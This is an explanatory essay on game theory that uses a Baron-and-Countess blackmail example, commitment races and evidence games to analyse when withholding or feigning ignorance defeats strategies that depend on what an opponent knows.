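# Strategies that depend on what an opponent knows, and how withholding information defeats them

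## Knowledge, strategies and commitments in games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Some strategies it describes depend on what an opponent knows. A blackmailer earns nothing from a victim who never receives his letter, even though the letter doesn't mention what the victim knows. A headmaster who punishes only the pupils who knew the rule has to find out what each pupil knew.

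Both men can be countered by withholding information. The victim can go abroad without leaving an address, and the pupils can leave the rule book unread. The question of how widely this works comes up in bargaining theory, the economics of information and a debate among decision theorists about blackmail. Nobody seems to have proved a general answer, so the general argument is a reconstruction from work on particular cases. It requires a few terms from game theory.

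### Games and payoff tables

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Game Theory* defines a game as any situation in which at least one agent can do the best for herself only by anticipating how other agents will respond. For example, someone kicking a rock down a hill needs to know the rock's weight and the hill's slope, but someone who wants to kick a person down the hill also has to consider what that person expects and how he might hit back. The agents in a game are called players, and a payoff is a number that ranks an outcome by how much a player wants it. When chance is involved, the sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order.

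A complete description of a simple game lists the players, the actions each can take, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015). For two players with two actions each, this fits in a small table. In the game Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

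| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver dares** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action by the other player. In Chicken, the best response is to dare if the other driver swerves, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0, and to swerve if the other driver dares, for −1 instead of −10. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to what the others do, so nobody gains by changing only their own action. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither driver randomises, and in each, one driver dares and the other swerves.

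The game also has an equilibrium in which each driver dares with a probability of one in ten. Against such an opponent, swerving earns −0.1 on average, and daring earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, which is also −0.1, so neither driver has a reason to prefer either action. They crash in one meeting out of a hundred. Which of the three equilibria the drivers reach depends on what each expects of the other as well as on the payoffs, so each has a motive to influence the other's expectations.

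### Strategies as functions of what a player knows

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that gives an action for every situation that might arise. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, define it as a function from histories to actions, where a history is the record of everything that has happened in the game so far. But a player can act only on the part of the history he knows, so it is more useful here to treat a strategy as a function from his information state to his action. His information state is everything he knows or believes when he acts, including what he knows about the other player's strategy. If two situations look the same to him, his strategy must give the same action in both.

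The order in which players choose therefore matters less than what they know about each other's choices. Suppose two competing firms plan marketing campaigns and one settles its plan months before the other. If neither learns of the other's plan before choosing its own, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies their game as one of simultaneous moves. In Chicken, a driver who decides in advance to dare but tells nobody gains no advantage over one who decides at the last second.

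The second game comes from *The Blackmail Equation*, a post on decision theory. A Baron and a Countess have had an affair. The Countess can pay the Baron 10 or refuse. The Baron sees what she does, then either stays silent or reveals the affair, which would ruin them both. The Baron's payoff is listed first.

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron stays silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
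| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |

The Countess has two strategies, to pay or not to pay. The Baron has four, because he can choose either of his two actions in response to each of hers. The names below come from the post. The last two columns show what the Countess does if she knows the Baron's strategy and takes it as fixed, and the outcome.

| Baron's strategy | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best response | Result |
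|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Silent | Reveal | Pay | 10, −10 |
| Not-a-word | Silent | Silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Silent | Do not pay | 0, 0 |

Blackmail is the only strategy that earns the Baron anything. Carrying out the threat would be strange, though, because revealing the affair leaves him 100 worse off than staying silent, whether or not she has paid.

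### Commitments, threats, promises and warnings

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, gives the example of a driver in Chicken who removes his steering wheel. He can now only drive straight, so the other driver must either swerve and get −1 or crash and get −10. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, analyses a crisis game with the same structure, but a collision gives each side −5 instead of −10. When neither side can commit and both randomise, each escalates with a probability of 20 per cent and has an expected payoff of −0.2. A side that first makes its own retreat impossible has an expected payoff of 1. With the payoffs in the table above, the same move raises a driver's expected payoff from −0.1 to 1 if the other driver sees it.

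Schelling (1980) distinguished a plain commitment, which fixes what one will do, from a threat, which fixes how one will react. Someone who makes a threat commits himself to responding to an unwanted choice in a way that would also harm himself. If the response would be in his interest anyway, it is only a warning. In Schelling's terms, a landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says that he will shoot is making a threat.

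Slantchev defines a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the other side does as one wishes. A threat leaves its maker worse off if it fails, while a promise does so if it succeeds. The Baron's demand combines a threat with an offer of silence in return for money. He loses nothing by keeping the offer, since he prefers silence anyway, so his only difficulty is with the threat.

The Baron's threat is not credible if nothing binds him to carry it out. Suppose he demands money and the Countess refuses. His payoff is now 0 if he stays silent and −100 if he reveals the information, so he stays silent. The Countess can work this out beforehand, so she refuses. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same result in a formal model, where a threatener who cannot commit himself and would lose by carrying out the threat cannot extract money with it.

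Equilibrium alone does not ensure that a threat is credible. Blackmail and payment are best responses to each other because the Baron never has to carry out his threat if the Countess pays. Credibility also requires the threatened person to believe that the threatener would carry out the threat if the demand were refused.

The Baron can meet the condition by changing his own incentives. Schelling treated a commitment as a visible, irreversible penalty that a person attaches to every option except the one he has chosen. In the blackmail game, the Baron would have to attach a penalty of more than 100 to staying silent after the Countess refuses. With a penalty of 90, he would still be better off staying silent, and a Countess who knew the size of the penalty would refuse. With a penalty of 110, he would reveal the secret. If she knows that, she pays, because she would lose 10 by paying and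 100 by refusing.

### Knowledge about knowledge

That last step requires the Countess to know about the penalty. The Baron has a reason to take on the penalty only if he expects her to learn of it, so his beliefs about her knowledge matter as well as the knowledge itself.

Game theorists call a fact mutual knowledge if every player knows it. It is common knowledge if every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has heard that the instructor will be late but may think she is the only one who has. The fact is mutual knowledge until a student says it aloud. Nobody then learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge because everyone now knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

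Knowledge of strategies has the same layers, which Sierra Miranda and Studer record as strings of players. With C for the Countess and B for the Baron, the string CB means that the Countess knows the Baron's strategy, and BCB means that the Baron knows that she knows it. CB can hold without BCB, as when the Countess has learned of the Baron's plan from a servant. Sierra Miranda and Studer show that the longer strings matter in a position from Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where a player can safely make a certain move only if she knows that her partner knows her strategy. Otherwise she cannot count on him to draw the right inference from the move.

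### Rules that mention knowledge and effects that need it

The blackmailer and the headmaster depend on knowledge in different ways, and a definition makes the difference exact. Let *a* be the opponent's action, *k* his information state when he acts, and *r*(*a*, *k*) the player's response. The player has a knowledge-dependent rule if, for at least one action *a*, *r*(*a*, *k*) differs from *r*(*a*, *k*′) for some information states *k* and *k*′. Under such a rule, two opponents can take the same action and get different responses because they knew different things.

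A strategy has a knowledge-dependent effect if it succeeds only when the opponent knows of it, whatever the form of *r*. "Pay or I reveal" is the standard case. The Baron reveals if the Countess refuses, whatever she knew, so his rule does not depend on *k*. But if she has never heard of the demand, she will not pay, and the Baron's commitment then brings him −100.

The reverse case, in which a strategy depends on what others know but can succeed without their knowing the strategy, is just as ordinary. For example, a shopkeeper might give a discount only to customers who already know it exists. Two customers buying the same goods then pay different prices if only one of them knows about the discount, and the shopkeeper earns more when fewer customers know about it.

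Some strategies have both properties. Suppose the Countess adopts the rule "refuse those who knew I would refuse". Faced with a Baron who has bound himself, she loses 100 by refusing and 10 by paying. She might accept the larger loss to maintain a policy that discourages blackmailers, but the policy could not have discouraged a Baron who didn't know about it, so she pays him and saves 90. Her response to the same demand therefore depends on what the Baron knew. The policy's effect is knowledge-dependent too, because it prevents a demand only if the Baron hears of it in time.

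In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who tosses his coin to choose a side wins half the time on average, even if his opponent knows he is choosing this way.

A strategy is a function of the player's own information, which complicates rules that mention an opponent's knowledge. The Countess cannot directly observe what the Baron knows, so she has to rely on evidence, such as a receipt for a letter, a witness, or something he let slip. Even if her rule refers to what he knew, in practice her response varies with what he appears to have known.

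### Who can withhold information, and how

Withholding here means any act that prevents the opponent from having the relevant information, or prevents the player from seeing that the opponent has it. The opponent can do this himself by refusing to learn the information. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that a person who expects a threat may deter it by being unavailable for messages or destroying the channels of communication, even if his purpose is obvious. Open ignorance means that the player can verify that the opponent does not know.

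He can also learn something and hide that he knows it. He has secret knowledge if he knows something while the other player believes that he does not. Concealment works directly against a rule that depends on his knowledge, because the player following the rule can act only on what he appears to know. It is much less reliable against a threat. If the Countess has read the Baron's letter but pretends that it never came, she may persuade him not to commit himself, provided he has not already done so. If he has already committed himself to reveal unless she pays, she faces the same loss of 100 as if she had honestly refused.

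Finally, a third party can block the message. Schelling suggested a law, which he granted was perhaps impractical, requiring the authorities to immediately confine all the interested friends and relatives of anyone who had been kidnapped. The kidnapper would then have nobody to send his demand to and little prospect of a ransom. The relatives might well object, because once the kidnapping has happened they would want to receive the demand and pay it. The law would protect families only by making kidnapping unprofitable enough to deter it.

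## The argument that withholding information defeats a knowledge-dependent rule

The Countess refuses only those Barons who knew she would refuse. This rule saves her 90 each time an ignorant Baron has already bound himself, but it also means that later Barons do better if they have not heard of the rule.

The general argument has four premises:

1. Under the rule, an uninformed opponent does better than an informed one.
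2. The opponent can be uninformed, or can convincingly pretend to be.
3. This costs him less than he gains by it.
4. He responds to the gain, or some process that shaped him does.

If all four premises are true, the opponents the player wanted to influence will be uninformed or seem to be, and the rule will fail against them. This version of the argument is a reconstruction from discussions of blackmail, the economics of evidence and computer science. Each premise is false in some cases.

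### The condition for defeat

Let *v*(*k*) be the payoff that the opponent ends up with under the rule if he acts in information state *k*, and let *c*(*k*) be the cost of getting into that state. Let *v*\* be the payoff that the player meant the rule to leave him. The opponent defeats the rule if he can reach some state *k* for which

*v*(*k*) − *c*(*k*) > *v*\*.

If he only pretends, *k* is the state he appears to be in, and *c*(*k*) is the cost of the pretence.

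*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) studies a model of nearly this form. An agent holds some verifiable documents and decides which to show to a principal, who chooses his reward. The agent can withhold documents but cannot forge them. An agent whose true type is *t* can pass for any type in a set *L*(*t*), which includes *t*. If *t* can pass for *s* and *s* can pass for *r*, then *t* can pass for *r*. If *ρ*(*s*) is the reward for appearing to be type *s*, the agent receives the highest *ρ*(*s*) among the types in *L*(*t*).

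In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth. There is a 50 per cent chance that the professor has no evidence of his value, in which case he is worth 60 on average. There is a 25 per cent chance that he has good news, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90, and a 25 per cent chance that he has bad news, such as a rejection letter, and is worth 30. If the dean pays 90, 60 or 30 according to what he sees, a professor with a rejection letter withholds it and collects 60. Here *v*\* is 30, *v* for appearing to have no evidence is 60, and *c* is zero.

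In the classical models of this kind, as *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out, a piece of evidence costs nothing for an agent who has it and an infinite amount for one who doesn't. Computer scientists allow for costs in between when they study strategic classification, where people change their own features to get a favourable decision from a rule. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) gives the standard assumption that a person with features *x* picks the new features *x*′ that maximise *γf*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′), where *γ* is the value of a favourable decision, *f*(*x*′) is 1 if the rule accepts *x*′ and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the cost of the change. This is the same comparison of gain and cost, applied to features instead of information.

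### The cost of ignorance in the blackmail game

Suppose the Countess refuses any blackmailer who knew of her policy and pays any who did not. The table gives the Baron's payoffs if staying ignorant reduces his payoff by *c*.

| | Binds himself and demands 10 | Makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron knew of her policy** | −100 | 0 |
| **Baron did not know** | 10 − *c* | −*c* |

An informed Baron does best by making no threat, which leaves him with 0, as the Countess intended. A Baron who stays ignorant and makes his demand gets 10 − *c*, so the rule fails whenever *c* is below 10. If he can stay ignorant by leaving her letters unopened, and loses 1 in missed invitations by doing so, he ends up with 9. The Countess loses 10, as she would have with no policy. If the letters might also contain a cheque for 12, he does better to read them, and her rule works.

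A Baron who really does not know her policy is not guaranteed the 10 in the table, because he has to guess whether she will pay. If he thinks she will pay with probability *p*, his expected payoff from making the demand is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) similarly treats people who do not know a rule as acting on a probability distribution over the rules that might be in force. A Baron who is 85 per cent sure of payment therefore makes no threat, and gets nothing in return for the disadvantages of not knowing.

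A Baron who knows the policy can pretend he doesn't, but the Countess may find him out. If she does so with probability *q* after he has bound himself, his expected payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* − *c*, or 10 − 110*q* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of pretending. Even if *c* is zero, he expects to lose by pretending once she exposes more than one pretender in eleven. This low rate is enough because a refused threat ruins the Baron as well. *The Blackmail Equation* also mentions a blackmailer who is a stranger to the affair. If he would lose nothing by revealing it, his expected payoff is 10(1 − *q*) − *c*. When *c* is 1, he expects to gain by pretending as long as she exposes fewer than nine pretenders in ten.

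Some of the ignorant Barons whom the Countess pays would have bound themselves whatever her policy was. She made the exception for them, so paying them is not a failure of the rule. The damage comes from the Barons whom a policy of refusal would have kept away. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) makes a similar point about applicants who change their features to win acceptance, which harms the decision-maker only if she should have rejected them.

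### Getting into the uninformed state, and what it costs

The Baron cannot choose to forget what he has learned, so if he wants to be ignorant of the Countess's policy, he must usually avoid learning it in the first place. Once he knows it, he can only hide that he knows. If the Countess explains it to him in front of witnesses, he cannot hide that either, and the premise that he can be ignorant or pretend to be is false. She therefore has a reason to tell him in person, and he has a reason to avoid meeting her.

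It is easier to pretend to know less than to pretend to know more. In one of Hart and colleagues' models, a type is the set of possibilities that a person has not yet ruled out, so a larger set means less knowledge. Someone who has narrowed the possibilities down to one can present himself as still considering several, but someone still considering several cannot prove that he has narrowed them down. In the blackmail game, a Baron who has the Countess's letter can pass for one who has only heard a rumour about her, or who has heard nothing. She therefore gains little by refusing to pay Barons who have the letter if she still pays those who have heard the rumour.

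A person who avoids one fact tends to miss others, so the harm of staying ignorant is easy to underestimate. A Baron who avoids all news of the Countess may not hear that she has lost her money or has already confessed to her husband. *The Commitment Races problem*, a post about agents who hurry to bind themselves before others do, describes the general trade-off. An agent who gives in to any commitment he has learned of can gain by committing before he learns what others have committed to. But he also has a reason to wait, because he would choose a better commitment if he knew more. If both sides commit without learning what the other has done, the result can be as bad as when both drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels.

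The Baron runs the same risk if some Countesses refuse everyone. Suppose a share *s* of Countesses refuse only informed Barons, a share *u* refuse everyone, and the rest pay any Baron who has bound himself. A Baron who makes free inquiries threatens only the last group and earns 10(1 − *s* − *u*) on average. A Baron who stays ignorant and threatens every Countess he meets earns 10(1 − *u*) − 100*u* − *c* on average, which is 10*s* − 100*u* − *c* more than the informed Baron earns.

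If 30 per cent of Countesses excuse ignorance and 1 per cent refuse everyone, ignorance is worth 2 to the Baron before its cost. If 3 per cent refuse everyone, it is worth nothing. One Countess who never pays therefore offsets the benefit of ignorance created by ten who excuse it, but she loses heavily whenever an ignorant Baron reaches her.

### How someone can choose not to know a rule

Unlike the professors and applicants, the Baron has to be ignorant of the rule itself. The professor knows the dean's salary policy and hides a letter about something else. The standard models of strategic classification likewise assume that people know the rule perfectly, which *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* counts among their limitations. The Countess refuses the Baron if he knows her policy, but if he does not know it, he seems to have no reason to avoid learning it. It is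 then hard to understand how he could respond to the gain from ignorance, as the argument assumes, because he would have to know about the gain.

The headmaster's pupils avoid this difficulty because they can know that he excuses anyone who has not read the rule book and still not know what the book forbids. It is much harder to know the Countess's exception without also knowing the policy it qualifies.

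Her original wording also lets the Baron's expectation determine whether she pays. Suppose he has heard that she refuses "those who knew I would refuse" and pays the rest. If he is convinced that she will refuse him, she does, and his conviction counts as knowledge. If he is convinced that she will pay, he does not know that she would refuse, so she pays, and he is right again. Both outcomes are consistent with the rule, so a Baron who understands this can expect payment and get it. To prevent this, the Countess has to refuse those who knew of her *policy*, whether or not they expected to be paid.

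A person who has never conceived of such a policy cannot plan around it. Game theorists call this unawareness and distinguish it from uncertainty, in which a person has the possibility in mind but does not know whether it is true. According to *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023), a strategy in such games cannot be a plan that a player makes in advance for every situation, because he may be unable to conceive of some of those situations when he plans. An unaware Baron therefore cannot have chosen his unawareness as part of a strategy. But the argument requires only that someone or something responded to the gain, which can happen in several ways.

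In the simplest case, the Baron is uncertain instead of unaware. He may know that some Countesses excuse ignorance but not know whether this one does. He can then use the calculation with *s* and *u* to decide whether to inquire, and he can have a reason to leave her letters unopened without knowing what is in them. The Countess then has to decide how strong a suspicion counts as knowledge.

A Baron who has learned of the policy can also hire an agent, tell him only that Countesses usually pay, and send him to make the demand. The agent doesn't know about the policy, so the Baron collects 10 less the agent's fee. A commenter on *Blackmail, continued*, a post about whether a reputation for refusing can protect people, suggests that an ordinary American prosecutor behaves like a short computer script. He threatens the defendant with many charges, asks for a reasonable sentence if the defendant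 pleads guilty and a severe one otherwise, and ignores any policy the defendant has signalled.

Whether such a prosecutor supports the argument depends on why his superiors keep the script. If they keep it because it produces guilty pleas, each plea encourages them to go on using it, even though the prosecutor himself does not respond to the gain. If they would keep it regardless of the results, yielding to him encourages nobody.

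A third possibility is for a person to arrange his own ignorance in advance. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about bargaining between superintelligent AI systems, recommends this to both sides. Each commits itself to a share of a pie before it looks at the other's commitment. If both commit to taking 49 per cent, there is no conflict. The post also considers the case where both commit to 51 per cent and to a limited punishment. Each side destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If *x* is the share that each finally keeps, *x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*), so *x* is 47. Both sides end up with less than 49 per cent because they chose blindly, but a small misjudgement does not lead to disaster.

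The post's author later described a possibly fatal flaw in this solution. The flaw is the Countess's exception in another setting. He imagines an opponent that has turned itself into a "rock with an ultimatum", which makes one demand and cannot change it. A player might resolve to yield to such a rock only if it became one before realising that he would make this exception. This gives him better outcomes against the rocks he meets, and it seems to create no new ones, since he does not yield to anyone whom the exception influenced. But opponents who do not know that turning into a rock would work can then win by doing it, and the race to commit may start again.

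Finally, ignorance can spread among blackmailers without any of them choosing it or understanding why it is profitable. Imagine a town where every Countess pays only blackmailers who don't know her policy. Of the town's 100 blackmailers, 95 inquire about their victims and 5 never do. The inquirers learn the policy and earn nothing, and a fifth of them give up the trade each year. The others get paid, and each of them trains one apprentice a year to work the same way. After four years, 80 blackmailers never inquire and about 39 do. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that successful habits spread.

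The Countess might keep her exception secret so that nobody could seek ignorance because of it, but research on secret decision rules suggests that this may not work. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that when a firm hides its rule, users try to learn it from what they can observe and then game it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who know only past rules, such as students who assume that this year's admission rule resembles last year's. In the model, they respond to a weighted average of earlier rules, and a number *γ* between 0 and 1 represents how long they remember. Hiding the current rule then increases the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor of 1/(1 − *γ*), or by a factor that depends on how many starting profiles lead to the same altered one. With *γ* at 0.9, the first factor is 10. These results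 concern people who change their features, not their knowledge of the rule, so they do not carry over directly, but they do show that people can adapt to a rule that nobody has announced.

### Counting chosen ignorance as knowledge

An obvious fix is for the Countess to treat a Baron who chose to be ignorant of her policy as if he had known it. She would then refuse to pay anyone who knew the policy and anyone who avoided learning it so that she would pay them. The law often treats people similarly when they deliberately avoid finding out what they are carrying or selling.

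She excused ignorant Barons because a policy they had not heard of could not have deterred them. The same reason applies to a Baron who avoided her letters on purpose but never heard that she counts this against him. The new clause could not have deterred him, and refusing him will still cost her 90 more than paying. If she excuses him, Barons gain by not knowing about the new clause. She can add a further clause against those who avoided learning of it, but some Barons will not have heard of that one, and so on. This is easier for the Baron, who can stay ignorant of every clause in a letter by not opening it.

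A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* went through the first steps of this regress. He suggested that the Countess should yield only to irrational blackmailers, meaning those who would threaten her even if she were absolutely committed to refusing. He excluded anyone who had deliberately become irrational because of this exception. Another commenter objected that this describes "any old normal blackmailer". The first replied that normal blackmailers mostly leave people alone if they know the threat won't work, and so are not irrational in the required sense. They disagree about whether ordinary blackmailers consider their chances of success. If they don't, the exception covers nearly every blackmailer the Countess meets, and she pays nearly all of them, but if they do, it covers very few.

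The Countess can end the regress by dropping the reference to knowledge from her rule and refusing anyone whose demand would have been less likely if she had refused everybody. This rule covers the Baron who leaves letters unopened, the Baron who hires an ignorant agent and the blackmailer who inherited a profitable habit, regardless of what any of them knew, and it still exempts the fallen tree.

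But the Countess now has to find out why a particular Baron came to threaten her, which may be harder than finding out what he knew. An honestly ignorant agent can pass any test of his own knowledge even if his employer knew everything. A reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that such concealment stops working once it becomes common. If most rocks are made by people hiding their own unfair demands, other players will come to suspect every rock and refuse them all. That would protect the Countess against manufactured ignorance, but it would also end her exception for the honestly ignorant.

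She does not need certainty, however. If a Baron who sends an ignorant agent would be ruined by a refusal, he is in the same position as the pretender, and she can deter him by tracing more than one in eleven of these agents back to their employers. The objection that she could never know enough about her blackmailers is therefore too strong in this game, though it is more convincing if the person who arranged the ignorance loses nothing when the threat fails.

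Another repair is to reward Barons for admitting what they knew. A Baron who loses nothing by feigning ignorance already expects 10, so the Countess would have to give him at least 10 for his admission, and she meant to refuse such Barons. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, find the same obstacle in a class of problems where a principal divides something among several agents. In their simplest case, a dean has one job slot that every department wants. A department with unfavourable evidence about its likely candidate withholds it. The dean could get the evidence by promising to favour departments that disclose it, but he wants it so that he can favour those departments less.

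### Safe rules and unheard threats

The argument may seem to imply that only a constant rule, with the same response to every information state, is safe from this kind of manipulation. That is too strong. Let *c*(*k*, *k*′) be the cost of moving from state *k* to state *k*′, or of pretending to have done so. An opponent gains nothing by manipulating his information if, for every state *k* and every state *k*′ that he can reach from it,

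*v*(*k*′) − *c*(*k*, *k*′) ≤ *v*(*k*).

A constant rule meets this condition, and so do many others. If staying ignorant lowers an opponent's payoff by 4, a player can safely give ignorant opponents 3 more than informed ones. He can also favour informed opponents by any amount if they can prove what they know, because ignorant ones cannot produce the proof. For example, if a headmaster gives a prize to every pupil who can recite the school rules, no pupil gains by leaving the rule book unread, and the prize gives them a reason to learn the rules, which may be what he wanted.

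The dean can repair his salary policy in the same way. In Hart and colleagues' solution, he pays 90 for good news and 50 for either bad news or no news. The 50 is the average value of the professors who show him no good news, (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30) / 0.75, so he treats silence as somewhat bad news. A professor with a rejection letter then gains nothing by hiding it, but the dean has to pay him the same 50 as a professor with no letter, who is worth 60.

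Hart and colleagues show that the dean cannot do better by committing to a policy in advance. To make a professor reveal bad news he could hide, the dean would have to pay more for bad news than for silence, although the professor with bad news is worth less. In general, a principal in their model can usefully separate people with more evidence from those with less only if the people with more evidence are also worth more to him. The Countess does not meet this condition, because she wants the better-informed Barons to do worse, and they can pass for the less-informed ones.

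A constant rule can also fail if the opponent does not know about it. Constancy removes the reward for ignorance, but the Baron's constant threat still fails against a Countess who never receives it. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which a player receives 2 if he keeps his commitment to himself and 3 if he reveals it. The Countess has the same problem if she refuses everyone. No Baron can gain by avoiding news of her policy, but one who has not heard of it may still bind himself and make his demand, and each loses 100 when she refuses.

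## Threats and commitments that fail when nobody sees them

A threat can change a person's choice only if she hears of it before she chooses. The Baron should threaten the Countess only if he is at least about 91 per cent sure that she will pay, and a lost letter leaves him as badly off as a refusal. If one letter in ten goes astray, he is better off leaving her alone, even if she would pay whenever a letter reached her.

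The extreme case is a commitment that nobody has heard of. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on Earth after a nuclear attack, but has not yet announced it when an American general orders his bombers to attack. The machine is irreversible and its penalty could not be larger, but while it is secret it deters nobody and still exposes the Soviet Union to the risk that it will go off.

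### Being out of reach

Schelling, whose 1956 essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gives an example of a commitment that works only if the other side knows about it. A man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, including the lost bet, so he would refuse. A seller who knows about the bet and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept that price, and the buyer gains $4,000. A seller who does not know about the bet may hold out for $17,000, and then there is no sale. Without the bet, the buyer could have paid $17,000 and gained $3,000. Schelling calls the bet "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller fully understands it.

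A person who expects a threat can therefore protect himself by being hard to reach. Schelling notes that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Employers who rotate watchmen, or assign them in random pairs, protect them from threats and limit the bribes they can take. Similarly, a government can give its trade delegates authority to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars. The other side then gains nothing by threatening a higher tariff on something else, because the delegates cannot respond. The blog post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes a passage from the book about a firm that hires an agency to collect its debts. The agency passes the firm's demands to the debtors, but the debtors' pleas and threats do not reach the firm.

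A negotiator can sometimes defeat a commitment by keeping a bystander uninformed. A union may stake its reputation on a wage of $2, so that accepting less would weaken it in talks with other employers. This works only if those employers learn both what the union demanded and what it accepted. The management bargaining with the union already knows the demand, but it can insist on secret talks. The union then has no reputation at stake, so its demand is no longer a commitment.

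Being unreachable can also help a bargainer press his own demands. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. When two people bargain face to face, the first to attach those words to an offer wins. When they bargain by letter, an offer binds its writer on signing, but the other person learns of it only when it arrives, so both may sign incompatible offers and end up with no deal. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has the advantage. The other person knows that her offer can't deter him from signing his own, and that she can prevent a deadlock only by not committing herself to an incompatible one.

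The blog post illustrates this with two parachutists who land far apart in the mountains and have to meet. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive. He announces where he is and sits down, so the other has to do all the climbing. A commenter objected that someone who sabotaged his own radio might well break the transmitter too, or describe his hill so badly that nobody could find it.

Schelling noted that communication is often possible but not entirely reliable, and that some evidence of a commitment spreads through newspapers or hearsay. He did not work out how reliable communication has to be for a commitment to work. Economists took up that question in the 1990s, and their first answer was surprising.

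### A slightly unreliable report

Models of commitment usually assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees his move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these two assumptions. His example is a small game that one can read as competition between two bakers. The leader bakes either a large or a normal batch, and the follower bakes either a small or a normal one. The leader's payoff is listed first.

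| | Follower bakes small | Follower bakes normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader bakes large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader bakes normal** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower cannot see what the leader has baked, the leader bakes a normal batch, which earns him 1 more than a large one whatever she does. She expects this and also bakes a normal batch, so each gets 4. If she sees his batch before she bakes, he can commit himself to a large one. She then bakes a small batch, because it earns her 2 instead of 1, and he gets 5, which is 1 more than when she cannot see his batch. Economists call this second case a Stackelberg game, after the economist who analysed such competition in 1934.

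Now suppose the follower relies on a neighbour who tells her which batch the leader baked and is wrong one time in a hundred. Bagwell found that if neither baker randomises, the leader loses the whole advantage, however rarely the neighbour is wrong. If the follower is sure that the leader bakes a large batch, she treats a report of a normal one as a mistake and bakes a small batch anyway. The leader can then bake a normal batch and get 6, so a large batch cannot be part of an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both bake normal batches and the follower ignores the neighbour.

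A leader can lose his whole advantage, rather than about 1 per cent of it, when the follower's report of his move has an error rate of 1 per cent. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) traces this result to the assumption that, in equilibrium, each player correctly predicts the other's strategy. If the leader does not randomise, the follower already knows what he will do. She learns nothing from the report, so she has no reason to act on it, and he has no reason to try to influence it.

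Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding randomised strategies. They showed that his game always has an equilibrium with randomising that comes close to the leader's preferred outcome when the error rate is small. In the bakers' game, let *ε* be the neighbour's error rate and suppose the leader bakes a large batch with probability 1 − *ε*. A report of a normal batch is then equally likely to be right or wrong, because both cases have probability *ε*(1 − *ε*). After such a report, the follower expects 2.5 from either size of batch, so she is willing to randomise. If she bakes a small batch with probability

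(1 − 4*ε*) / (2 − 4*ε*),

the leader also expects the same from both of his choices and is willing to randomise as well. After a report of a large batch, she always bakes a small one.

With an error rate of 1 per cent, the leader bakes a large batch 99 per cent of the time and expects 4.99. At 10 per cent, he expects 4.875. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of this example for different error rates and found that an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the report is right at least three times in four. Even at that limit, the leader expects 4.5. For smaller error rates, there is also an equilibrium in which he rarely bakes a large batch and expects only slightly more than 4.

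The game therefore has one equilibrium in which the leader keeps almost all of his advantage and two in which he has little or none. Van Damme and Hurkens used a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, and it selects the one that is good for the leader. Oechssler and Schlag (2000) studied processes of learning and evolution in Bagwell's example, and according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, almost all of these left the leader with no advantage.

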